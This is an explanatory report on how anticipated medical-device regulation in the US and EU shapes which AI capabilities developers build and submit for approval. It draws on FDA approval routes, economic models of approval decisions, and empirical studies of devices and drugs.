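# How Expected Regulation Shapes Which AI Capabilities Developers Build

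## How approval works and what "narrow" and "verifiable" mean

Regulatory anticipation means choosing what to develop, submit for approval or sell based on the rules and reviews a developer expects to face later. It can arise wherever a product needs a public body's approval before sale. For artificial intelligence (AI), it is still unclear whether foreseeable approval routes lead developers to build narrow systems, meant for one or a few specified tasks, rather than general ones, which people can use for many tasks that nobody listed in advance. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where regulators publish their approvals product by product.

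Suppose a firm has a model that recognises a hundred different abnormalities on a chest X-ray. With more work, the same model could compare an image with last year's or draft the radiologist's report. Before the firm can sell any of this for medical use, it has to state what each function is for, collect images with known correct answers, and show how well the software does on them. Each function adds to the cost, so the firm chooses which ones to pursue. It might submit three abnormalities for approval and leave the other ninety-seven switched off. It might never build the report writer, or it might build it and sell it as a typing aid, with no claim about diagnosis. In all of these cases a hospital would see roughly the same thing, a product that does less than the technology allows, even though leaving an existing capability unused is a very different loss from never building it.

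### Intended use fixes the evidence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews products for a stated purpose, not models in the abstract. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a staff briefing for an advisory committee, explains this idea. Intended use is the general purpose of a product or its function, and it depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The firm's statements can show that intent, but so can the product's design or the way the firm distributes it. A developer therefore largely decides what use its product is reviewed for, though wording alone is not enough if the design points to some other use.

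A small change in software's purpose can affect whether the FDA regulates it. *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes, which probably falls outside FDA oversight. If the same software also suggests a diagnosis, the agency could regulate that function as a medical device. Applicants must also specify indications for use, meaning the particular conditions, patients and settings, and the evidence has to fit those too.

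FDA staff worried that they cannot easily assign a broad product to a risk class when they cannot tell where its intended use ends, and the risk class determines nearly everything that follows. They described an app that tells people whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug they want to take together, a low-risk product that the agency generally leaves alone. The same app built on generative AI may steer a patient toward an alternative treatment, a new function that nobody declared.

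Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, mostly avoid this difficulty because they generally have no medical intended use. The duty falls on the firm that puts one into a medical product. The FDA kept this position in an August 2026 discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model underneath. Approval therefore applies to uses, and a general capability can exist and improve without device review until somebody proposes to sell it for a medical use.

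### The three US routes

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. The agency has put most AI for radiology in Class II, according to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (Hillis, Visser and colleagues, 2024). Devices that need review can take one of three routes, which differ mainly in what the applicant can rely on.

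The cheapest and most common route is 510(k) clearance, in which the applicant compares its device with a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the US market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the firm must show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate. If the two devices have different technological characteristics, the firm must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days and often doesn't require a clinical trial.

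The comparison considers intended use before performance, so a product with a new intended use fails however accurate it is. In practice the match can be loose, and Hillis and colleagues cite critics who object that cleared AI devices have drifted somewhat from the tasks of their predicates. Generative AI may fail at the step after intended use. FDA staff thought a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness even if its intended use were identical to that of a conventional predicate.

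A product code is the FDA's label for a specific type of device. Hillis and colleagues counted 26 of them in use for radiology AI, some with a numerical performance threshold. For example, software under the code QFM, which moves images with suspected lesions up the radiologist's queue, must have an area under the curve above 0.95. The area under the curve is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the lesion than to a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing would yield 0.5. Many codes have no such minimum, but when one does, a developer knows the required score before collecting any images.

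By law, a new type of device with no suitable predicate starts in Class III. FDA guidance explains that this happens whatever the device's actual risk, because there is nothing on the market to compare it with. The De Novo route lets firms move low- and moderate-risk devices out of Class III, either after a failed 510(k) or directly. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the applicant proposes a class, explains which controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective, and supplies laboratory data, clinical data where relevant, and an account of benefits against risks. The agency aims to decide within 150 days, and it pauses the count whenever it asks for more information.

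If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new classification for that type of device. For Class II devices, it also publishes special controls, which are requirements specific to the type. Makers of stroke-triage software, for instance, must show how the device will provide effective triage. The newly authorised device can then serve as a predicate, as the first stroke-triage product did for dozens of later ones. NIH (2023) warns device developers that a first applicant's special controls will probably set the standard for similar devices that follow. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the firm may not sell it, though it can gather more data and try again.

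Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) describes these as devices for which the agency lacks the information to set adequate controls, and which sustain life, are substantially important in preventing impaired health, or pose a potentially unreasonable risk. The applicant cannot rely on an earlier device and needs robust clinical evidence of its own. Few AI products have taken this route so far.

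After a device is cleared, the firm needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any new intended use. Because AI developers often retrain their models, the FDA allows firms to file a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the original submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends including a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the firm can make those changes without filing again, whichever of the three approval routes it used.

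According to Sandalow and colleagues, planned changes must stay within the existing intended use and indications for use. A plan of this kind helps software get better at the task it already has, but does little for a firm that wants to turn a narrow product into a broad one by adding the ninety-seven missing abnormalities.

### The European route

Europe also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually known as the MDR, the manufacturer declares an "intended purpose" on the label, in the instructions and in its sales material. To count as a device under the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) from the MDCG, a coordination group of the member states, software must do something to data beyond storing it, transmitting it or running a simple search. It must also do so for the benefit of individual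 patients and have a medical purpose. The manufacturer considers the danger of a malfunction only after software qualifies as a device, when working out its class.

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, the key provision for software, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb or III if those decisions could cause death or a serious deterioration in health. Most radiology AI is Class IIa. The software is then assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to check products against the regulation. There are about 40 notified bodies, and a certificate from any one of them allows the product to be sold throughout the EU.

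Europe has no formal system for using earlier approvals as precedents. It has no predicates, and no fine-grained product types with special controls. All medical software shares a single code, which is used only to show which notified bodies may assess it. There is also no minimum score. The evidence required depends on the manufacturer's claims. Under the MDCG guidance, a manufacturer without clinical evidence for a medical claim may neither make the claim nor put the CE mark (the sign of European approval) on the product.

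The two systems therefore treat broader claims differently. A European applicant who adds an abnormality must support one more claim. A US applicant may need to do little extra if a predicate already covers the abnormality, but may have to file a De Novo request if none does. Hillis and colleagues judged that the European process typically lets a manufacturer win approval for broader features with less effort. They also suspected that the ease of 510(k) tempts US applicants to drop features that go beyond a predicate, but they had no data on firms' decisions. European rules are less flexible about later changes, because the MDR has no equivalent of the predetermined change plan and the manufacturer must ask each time whether a change is substantial.

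### Narrow is not the same as verifiable

How narrow a product is depends on how many tasks it is meant for, and has little to do with the size or training of the model inside it. FDA staff pointed out that software for spotting tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot for discussing the pathology report could run on the same foundation model. The tumour software would still be narrow, because it is meant for only one task.

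"Verifiable" is harder to define, because people use it for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others. In each case, someone other than the developer can do the checking.

The most familiar kind of verifiability is an output that a person can check. For example, software marks a collapsed lung, and a radiologist looks at the same image and agrees or disagrees. Hillis and colleagues observe that many current radiology products are verifiable in this way because they repeat work that radiologists could do themselves. They expect this kind of verifiability to weaken as products begin to predict future clinical outcomes, which a radiologist can't simply see in the image.

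A system's behaviour is testable if an examiner can run it on many inputs with known answers and count the errors, even if nobody can judge an individual output when it is produced. A program that predicts heart attacks over five years is testable if the examiner has old records of patients whose outcomes are now known. Device review relies mainly on this kind of verification, which for radiology AI has mostly meant measuring performance on retrospective data.

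A provable property is one that can be guaranteed mathematically. For example, an engineer might prove that software calculating insulin doses and driving a pump never commands more than a fixed maximum, whatever the input. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish this. But the proof does not show whether a dose below the maximum is right for the patient, because it covers only the stated property.

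A narrow system can fail to be verifiable. The MDCG guidance lists software that calculates a patient's risk of developing prostate cancer from an ultrasound finding, the patient's age and some laboratory values. The software is narrow because it performs one task and produces one number. But a doctor who reads "12 per cent" can't check it, even by waiting to see whether the patient develops cancer, because a 12 per cent risk is compatible with either outcome. Only a study that follows many patients for years could show whether the percentages are right.

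Nor does a verifiable system have to be narrow. Imagine an assistant that answers any question about a patient's file, in any hospital department, by quoting the relevant passage and giving its page. Nobody could list its uses in advance, but any nurse can turn to the page and see whether the quotation is accurate. (Whether the assistant has missed a more important passage is another matter, and much harder to check.)

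US law already gives some weight to whether a tool's recommendations can be checked. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One of several conditions, Sandalow and colleagues explain, is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That condition concerns whether a human can follow the reasoning, and a fairly broad tool could meet it.

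Still, narrow systems tend to be easier to test, because an examiner needs to know what inputs to expect and what counts as a right answer. Both are clear for a product designed for one abnormality. For a generative product with open-ended input, FDA staff conceded in 2024 that it would be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input.

The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests a way round this problem based on how societies license doctors, who aren't tested on every possible patient. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the proposal as benchmark tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, followed by confirmation in something closer to clinical use, such as running the software silently alongside real care. This approach could make a broad product testable by sampling. Lenz, an expert on device regulation,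 objects that the FDA paper never explains how a developer should derive acceptance criteria for a system whose outputs vary. That seems a fair complaint, because a developer can't foresee the result without a pass mark. The FDA paper states that it is for discussion and is neither guidance nor policy.

### Three responses to an expected review

An effect on development occurs when a firm never builds a capability, or builds it differently, because of the regulation it expects. An effect on filing occurs when the capability exists but the firm does not seek approval for it, or does not sell it in the country concerned.

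The law directly regulates the sale of devices. The FDA says a firm doesn't need a 510(k) to develop, evaluate or test a device, although clinical trials come under separate rules. The 510(k) requirement can therefore affect development only through what firms expect. A firm may estimate the cost of the review and its odds of clearance, and decide that the work isn't worth starting.

Filing effects are the easier of the two to detect, because the missing capability is visible somewhere else. The best evidence is a single algorithm with different approved functions in different places. Hillis and colleagues found several, including a chest X-ray product with 124 findings in its European version. A firm's own research papers can also be evidence if they describe functions that its US product lacks. Even then, regulation is only one possible cause. A firm may hold a function back from a country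 because hospitals there won't pay for it, or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit.

Effects on development leave much less evidence. A product that nobody built appears in no database, and its absence could also mean that the technology did not work, the training data did not exist or no customer wanted it. Comparing countries may not help, since a firm that counts on US sales to pay for a project might abandon it everywhere. A rule change that affects only some kinds of product is more useful, because researchers can compare what firms began to develop before and after it. Internal records of cancelled projects would be better still, but firms seldom publish them, so researchers usually rely on interviews and surveys. Sandalow and colleagues report, for example, that some manufacturers have discontinued promising tools and cited the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. Those manufacturers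 have an interest in lighter rules, however, and their testimony doesn't show how far along the tools were.

The remaining response is to avoid needing approval. Sandalow and colleagues describe developers who avoid explicit medical claims or present a product as a general wellness tool. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with firms concentrating on administrative work until the agency made its requirements clear. A firm may change only its wording, so that the software could still do what the label no longer mentions. Avoidance also affects development if the firm removes or rebuilds a function to stay outside the regulated category. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing successive versions of the product and its marketing, and by looking for products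 clustered just outside the legal boundary, especially if they move when the boundary does.

This response does not necessarily favour narrow products. An assistant for hospital paperwork can be as general as its maker likes, as long as it does not handle diagnosis or treatment.

The categories also blur over time. If a firm builds a function but cannot sell it in its largest market, the function brings in no revenue and collects no user data there, and the engineers may well leave it out of the next version. An effect on filing can therefore become an effect on development a few years later, and a study of a single moment will tend to miss the change.

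## Economic theory: why expected approval costs could favour narrow products

A developer can treat each extra capability as a small investment. An expected review adds two costs. The firm must pay for evidence it would not otherwise have collected, and the rest of the product may have to wait in the meantime. Adding the capability makes sense if

R > B + V + D

where R is the extra revenue the firm expects, B is the cost of building the capability, V is the cost of the validation that the review requires, and D is the revenue lost if the addition delays the whole product. (Hospitals would want some evidence even without a regulator, so V counts only the testing beyond that.)

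Suppose a chest X-ray product will earn $500,000 a month, and the firm could extend the software to recognise one more abnormality. The addition would bring in $600,000 over the product's life and cost $200,000 to build, so without regulatory review the firm would build it. Review would add $400,000 in validation costs and delay the launch by a month, losing $500,000 in sales. The total cost would then be $1.1 million, so the firm leaves the addition out. Nearly half of that cost comes from delaying the original product, so firms whose narrow products would sell best lose the most by holding them back for an addition.

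The firm could instead launch the original product first and submit the addition later. This avoids the delay but adds the fixed costs of a second submission. If those are $250,000, the total is $850,000, still too much for a finding worth $600,000. The firm would leave a finding worth $900,000 out of the first submission and add it in the second, so some narrow products may just be the first versions of broader ones.

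### The cost of proving many findings

Suppose the firm wants to show that its software catches 90% of the cases of some disease. It wants to estimate this percentage, the sensitivity, to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. All 138 images must show the disease, because healthy patients reveal nothing about sensitivity. If the firm draws images at random and 1% of them show the disease, it needs about 13,800 images. At a prevalence of 0.1% it needs 138,000.

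Instead of drawing images at random, a firm can often search old radiology reports for positive cases, which is cheaper. It can also use one set of images for many findings. A random set large enough for a disease with 0.1% prevalence would contain about 1,380 cases of a disease with 1% prevalence. The rarest finding therefore determines how many images the firm needs, although experts still have to label them for every finding. Validating a hundred findings should cost much less than a hundred times the cost of validating one. Rare findings remain the worst investment, since their cases are hard to collect and few patients have them. Firms would therefore build products that cover common abnormalities and omit rare ones, which is less narrow than building one product per disease.

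The risk of failure also grows with the number of findings. Suppose each finding passes review with probability 0.97, independently of the others, and one failure holds up the whole submission. The chance that every finding passes is then about 86% for five findings and 5% for a hundred.

Both assumptions make breadth look worse than it may be. Findings that share a model and a set of test images will tend to pass or fail together, which raises the chance that all hundred pass. More importantly, the 5% figure depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat one weak finding in a long list. The firm may be able to drop weak findings and keep the rest. It would then lose about three findings in a hundred, plus some time, and breadth would be only a small disadvantage.

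### Forces that favour broader products

Some costs are charged once per submission, however much it covers. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, the standard fee for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 is $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request and $636,732 for premarket approval. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. Submitting a separate 510(k) for each of a hundred findings would therefore cost about $2.9 million in standard fees, while a single 510(k) covering all of them would cost $28,653, if the agency accepted it.

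Congress created these fees in 2002. They made the FDA's policy on combined submissions more important, as Law Journal Newsletters' *News from the FDA* (2004) noted when the agency first issued guidance on the subject. The current version, the FDA's *Bundling Multiple Devices or Multiple Indications in a Single Submission* (2007), applies to firms that want to include several devices or indications in one application.

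Bundling more findings into one submission spreads the fee over more of them, but it also makes any given finding more likely to be delayed by another's failure. Suppose the 510(k) fee is the only fixed cost, each finding earns $10,000 a month, and any failure delays the whole submission by six months. With the same 97% pass rate, the cheapest batch has four findings. If the firm paid the De Novo fee instead, the cheapest batch would have twelve. Firms also pay staff and consultants to prepare each submission, so real batches should be larger than the official fees alone imply.

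Approval can also raise demand by certifying quality. Grennan and Town (2015) studied this effect in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, using data on coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, the FDA required large trials of a stent's effectiveness, while European approval required much less evidence. European doctors could therefore choose between stents that were in US trials and stents that were not. Over their first two years on the European market, usage of the stents in US trials rose and became less erratic, while usage of the others changed much less. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors were learning from the US trials, and they found practically no sign that doctors learned from using the stents.

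They estimate that longer testing before sale would have raised the total benefit to European buyers and makers by 5 to 8%. But a trial can reduce sales of the product it tests. Johnson & Johnson acquired a stent called CoStar before its main US trial, when small early studies looked promising. The trial showed that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market fell sharply.

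The lesson from stents is limited for AI in two ways. First, all the stents in the comparison already had European approval, so doctors were responding to the trial data rather than to a certificate, and a 510(k) based on old images gives buyers much less new information than those trials did. Second, a certificate covers only the functions on the label, so a firm that submits three findings out of a hundred gains nothing for the other ninety-seven. Buyers may also pay for some testing without any certificate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that can charge business customers more for safer AI because safety problems cost those customers money. V shrinks as buyers pay for more testing without a certificate.

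Clear rules also help, since a firm that knows what approval requires can estimate its costs and its chance of failure before it starts. But regulators find it easiest to write clear rules for products they already understand. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives an example from nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun accepting only applications based on "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors, which also had a head start from the US Navy's early use of them, came to dominate even though people at the time did not consider them the most promising design. If regulators write clear rules only for narrow AI products, developers will have more reason to build those products.

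### When the capability is nearly free to build

A foundation model can make the building cost, B, very small. Suppose the firm in the first example uses a model that already recognises the extra finding. The firm no longer has to spend $200,000 on building the capability, but validating the finding and submitting it separately would still cost $650,000, more than the $600,000 it would earn. The firm therefore does not submit it for review, even though the model has the capability. Without the foundation model, the firm would not have built the capability because of the same validation and submission costs.

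As AI capabilities become cheaper to build, approval costs have less effect on whether firms develop them and more on whether firms file for approval. But the building cost rarely falls to zero. A model that describes X-rays well in a demonstration may need a lot of work before it is reliable enough for a medical claim, and a firm may decide against that work because of the expected review. The developer of the underlying foundation model sells to many industries, so one country's device rules will have little influence on what it trains.

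Those rules fall on the device maker instead. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this division of labour in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general-purpose developer first invests in a technology's performance and safety, a specialist then adapts it to one field, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

A weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose developer knows the specialist must meet it anyway and cuts its own spending on safety. In one numerical example with three specialists, this lowered safety in two of the three fields. Suitable minimums for both firms raised safety, and in some cases left both firms better off. The model has no variable for the number of functions. But if general-purpose developers leave the checking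 to others, every device maker must pay for its own, and small ones may be able to afford it for only a few functions.

### Models of the decision to apply

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, give a more formal account of a firm's choice. The firm privately knows how effective its product is. The regulator announces in advance the p-value it will accept, which is the highest tolerable probability that a product no better than existing ones would do this well by chance. The firm then decides whether to apply and how many people to test, so as to maximise

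R × (probability of passing) − (c₀ + c × n)

where c₀ is the fixed cost of applying, c is the cost per person tested and n is the number of people.

Only products above a certain level of effectiveness are worth submitting for approval, and a stricter test raises that level. Beyond some point, which depends on revenue, makers of ineffective products no longer apply, so a stricter test only keeps out effective ones. Using rough public figures for drugs, Hossain and colleagues found that the FDA's usual threshold of 0.05 was about right for products with typical revenue. For a cancer drug earning around $5 billion over its lifetime, they put that point between 0.1 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.05 may therefore discourage firms from testing some effective drugs with low revenue. Products that detect rare findings on X-rays have the same problem, since they earn little and each positive case is expensive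 to find.

The opposite mistake is possible when tests are cheap. As *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains, the developer of a non-compliant product gains from applying whenever its chance of passing by luck exceeds the cost of applying divided by the revenue from approval. With a 5% chance, the developer gains if the revenue is more than twenty times the cost. If each capability were tested separately, a developer could likewise gain by padding a product with functions that don't work. Of a hundred such functions, each with a 5% chance of passing, five would pass on average. A regulator that wants broader products therefore can't just make the tests cheaper and leave the pass mark unchanged.

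### Giving up on uncertain projects

The firm in that model decides once, but in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) it collects evidence continuously and can stop at any time. A product is either good or bad. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that it is good, and they both see every result. The firm pays for the research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The firm continues until the estimate rises to the regulator's approval standard or falls so low that further research isn't worth the money.

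The main result for regulatory anticipation is that a higher approval standard makes firms give up sooner, because bad news is more discouraging when approval is further away. Even a firm that never gave up would win approval less often. If a project starts with an estimated 40% chance of being good, that estimate will at some point reach 80% in half of all cases, but 95% in only about 42%.

Henry and Ottaviani also compare regulators that can commit to a standard in advance with those that cannot. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence will demand too much, because the firm pays for it. A regulator that commits in advance will choose a lower standard, so the firm does more research before giving up, and both sides benefit. When research is expensive or delay is costly, society may do better still by giving the firm more control, with one chance to apply when it chooses. This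 approves more bad products but loses fewer good ones.

Their model has only one product, so it does not directly compare broad products with narrow ones. If each capability is a separate project, firms should first drop those with doubtful prospects or expensive tests. An open-ended report writer probably has both problems, as does a narrow program that predicts heart attacks over five years. On this account, approval costs favour capabilities that are easy to verify, and they favour narrow ones only if those are also easy to verify. Generative devices also lack acceptance criteria, which Lenz criticised, and this puts broad products close to the situation without commitment, in which firms give up soonest.

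### Models of gradual adoption and staged release

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might be dangerous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that there won't be one.

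The best policy is to adopt gradually. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, the harm is one to five times a sector's output, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would do more damage. Firms bear only part of the harm, so without regulation they adopt too early. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If separate taxes are impractical, the regulator can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

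In this model, regulation affects where firms use a technology but not what they develop, because the technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the regulator does. A developer that expected such a policy would start with low-risk uses, such as hospital paperwork, and could make its system as general as it liked. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, so trials have no role in the model.

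Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. In their model, a developer already has an algorithm and can release it to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. Testing on more users improves the chance of learning about its harms. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

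Taxes work badly under these conditions. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual harm, so the tax hardly deters it. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, which the developer could misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage approval does better. When uncertainty is high, the regulator first limits the number of test users, then uses the results to permit a full release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this gives the best outcome for society if a release is reversible. If it isn't, the regulator can only allow or forbid the algorithm at the start.

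A staged release looks attractive for broad systems because nobody has to list every function beforehand. The model makes it look especially inexpensive because it treats the harm from an algorithm as a single quantity, however many functions the algorithm has. In practice, the sample-size problem would return, because a trial that had to measure sensitivity for a disease found in one patient in a thousand would still need about 138,000 patients. Guerreiro and colleagues also omit the fixed costs of testing, and acknowledge that including these costs would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released.

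A regulator could also rely on liability after harm occurs. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing lines of research with uncertain harms and finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Under pure liability, a firm deciding whether to add a capability would replace V and D with the damages it expected to pay. It would avoid functions likely to hurt someone but have less reason to avoid those that are only expensive to test.

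### Predictions that data could refute

None of these models includes a choice between narrow and general products, so the claim that approval makes AI narrower rests on the simple rule at the start. Several of its implications could be false.

If review costs keep products narrow, similar software that needs no review should be broader. If it is equally narrow, that would suggest another cause, such as weak technology or hospitals' buying habits. Among reviewed products, developers should cover common findings before rare ones of similar medical value. The comparison has to account for medical value because detecting a rare emergency may be worth more to a hospital than detecting a common but harmless abnormality.

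Once the first De Novo authorisation for a function has lowered later applicants' costs, other firms should add that function fairly soon. If firms that could already build it still do not add it, the approval route was probably not what stopped them.

Foundation models should widen the gap between what firms' software can do and what firms submit for approval. If the functions missing from a US submission are also missing from the firm's research papers and the foreign versions of its software, the firm's choice of what to submit can't alone explain their absence. Researchers would then have to examine whether expected approval costs affected what the firm developed, or whether there was a technical limit.

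A planned change in FDA fees could test the bundling argument. The FDA plans to lower submission fees for US firms and have foreign firms contribute more under its next fee agreement, due in 2027. If fixed costs encourage bundling, US firms should begin to split their submissions and foreign firms should combine theirs. Any shift may be small, because fees are only part of the cost of a submission.

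## Evidence from earlier medical devices and drugs

Approval records for drugs and conventional medical devices go back decades. In that time, some reviews became cheaper or more predictable while comparable ones did not change, and economists have used these differences to estimate how firms respond. Most of the results concern the amount of innovation, such as how many patents firms file or products they submit. Fewer concern its direction, meaning which of several possible products firms choose to develop, although other fields offer examples, such as pollution rules that forced firms to develop new technology. The distinction matters because a rule could halve the number of new AI products without making the remaining ones narrower.

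### The cost of going first

Delay is one of the drawbacks in the decision rule for adding a capability. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device in a product code spent 34% longer under review, or 7.2 months, than the first follower, meaning the first device whose maker applied after the pioneer had won approval. The comparison adjusted for the year, the medical specialty, the firm's record with the FDA and whether the device qualified for faster review. The data cover 847 high-risk devices, in 249 product codes, that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007 and that went through premarket approval. An earlier version in Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the method in full.

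Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, each later place in the queue for a given disease group added about 2% to the review time. Stern attributes the difference to drug applications following a settled format, usually with three phases of trials, while devices vary too much for the FDA to write one set of trial rules for all of them. She estimates that the delay costs a device pioneer about 7% of what it spends to bring a high-risk device to market. The pioneer did benefit from having its product code to itself for 3.8 years on average.

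One possible explanation for the delay is that reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Stern tested this using the way the FDA assigns product codes. In 1984 the agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. From 1997 it gave some later models new product codes because of design changes such as a second electrode in the heart. The first model in each of these codes was formally a new type of device, but reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked.

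Stern sorted cardiovascular devices into eight groups by function, such as pacemakers, stents and heart valves. Being first in a product code added five to seven months to approval time, even after she accounted for whether the device was also first in its functional group. She found no detectable effect of being first in a functional group. But only eight devices were first in their groups, and the margin of error was about eleven months either way, so technical novelty could still have a substantial effect.

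The evidence on the effect of missing guidelines is more direct. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate four kinds of cardiovascular device, covering nine product codes that already had approved products. Average review times then fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months, depending on the kind of device. Stern matched each of the 64 applications in these codes with two similar ones from codes without guidance, and estimated that guidance shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or 41%.

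Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which devices to write it for. Approval data also leave out applications still under review, so the recent applications that do appear tend to be those approved quickly. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 for this reason, but she had to use later applications to test the effect of guidance. The true reduction may therefore be smaller than 6.1 months.

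A large firm can bear such a delay more easily than a small one. Stern classified cardiovascular device firms as likely to be short of money if they were privately held, had annual revenue of no more than $500 million and had no larger parent company. Under three versions of this definition, these firms made up 7 to 17% of pioneers and 14 to 23% of followers. They were less common among pioneers, as expected, but the statistical evidence for the difference is modest under two of the definitions and absent under the third. The data also include only approved products, so they cannot show whether small firms abandoned pioneering devices or never considered them.

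These findings bear on which devices firms develop as well as how many, since an extra regulatory burden on the first device in a category pushes firms toward existing categories. Those categories need not be narrow. A narrow AI tool in a new category would face the extra burden, while a broad tool with clear guidance might not. Clear requirements now exist mostly for narrow tools, so a push toward existing categories is hard to distinguish from a push toward narrow tools.

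The 7.2-month figure probably does not apply to AI, because all of Stern's devices went through premarket approval, while most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, which is open only to followers. The nearest equivalent of her pioneer is a De Novo applicant, whose special controls then give later firms a kind of guidance. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (2024) applies Stern's distinction between technical and procedural uncertainty to medical software in Europe. It reports that a lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market, and that acquiring the missing skills adds to their costs.

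### Moving a device type to a lighter route

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA lowered the risk class of an entire device type. The main results concern 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Firms could then use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of mostly young companies, which reported average FDA-related costs of about $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k).

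Rogers compared the 12 types with three other groups, because a before-and-after comparison alone could not separate the effect of reclassification from general growth in medical technology. The first group had similar numbers of patents and submissions beforehand but kept its class. The second treats similar conditions at similar risk, and the third consists of types that the FDA moved to Class II only after 2015. Each estimate is the change in the 12 types minus the change in a comparison group.

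| Yearly average per device type | Before the change | Increase relative to types with similar records | Increase relative to types for similar conditions | Increase relative to types reclassified later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 8.3 | 11.6 | 24.9 | 23.5 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.05 |
| Firms making their first FDA submission | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

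Rogers uses these numbers to derive a headline increase of 140 to 315% in patent filings and FDA submissions, though the highest estimate in the table is about 337%. But the starting levels were low. A 315% increase in submissions took an average device type from about one new device a year to four. The 600% increase in first-time firms was a change from one such firm every fourteen years to one every two. With only 12 device types, a few very active ones could also account for much of the average.

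Submissions jumped as soon as the change took effect, whereas patent filings rose gradually over several years. Rogers suggests that the early submissions included devices already on sale in Europe and finished products that firms had held back because approval cost too much. For these existing products, the change affected filing rather than development. The slow rise in patents looks more like an effect on development, because firms would mostly have already patented their existing inventions or lost the right to do so. The later patents also received roughly two to three times as many citations from other patents, which suggests that the increase did not come only from trivial ideas.

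The FDA typically announced these changes two years before they took effect, and Rogers measures the patent response from the announcement. For the preceding decade, patenting in the 12 types had followed much the same path as in the comparison group, so firms do not seem to have seen the changes coming. (The decision on contact lenses took about ten years to announce.)

Some other device types changed class because firms had petitioned the FDA. Patent filings for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large as for the 12 types in the main study.

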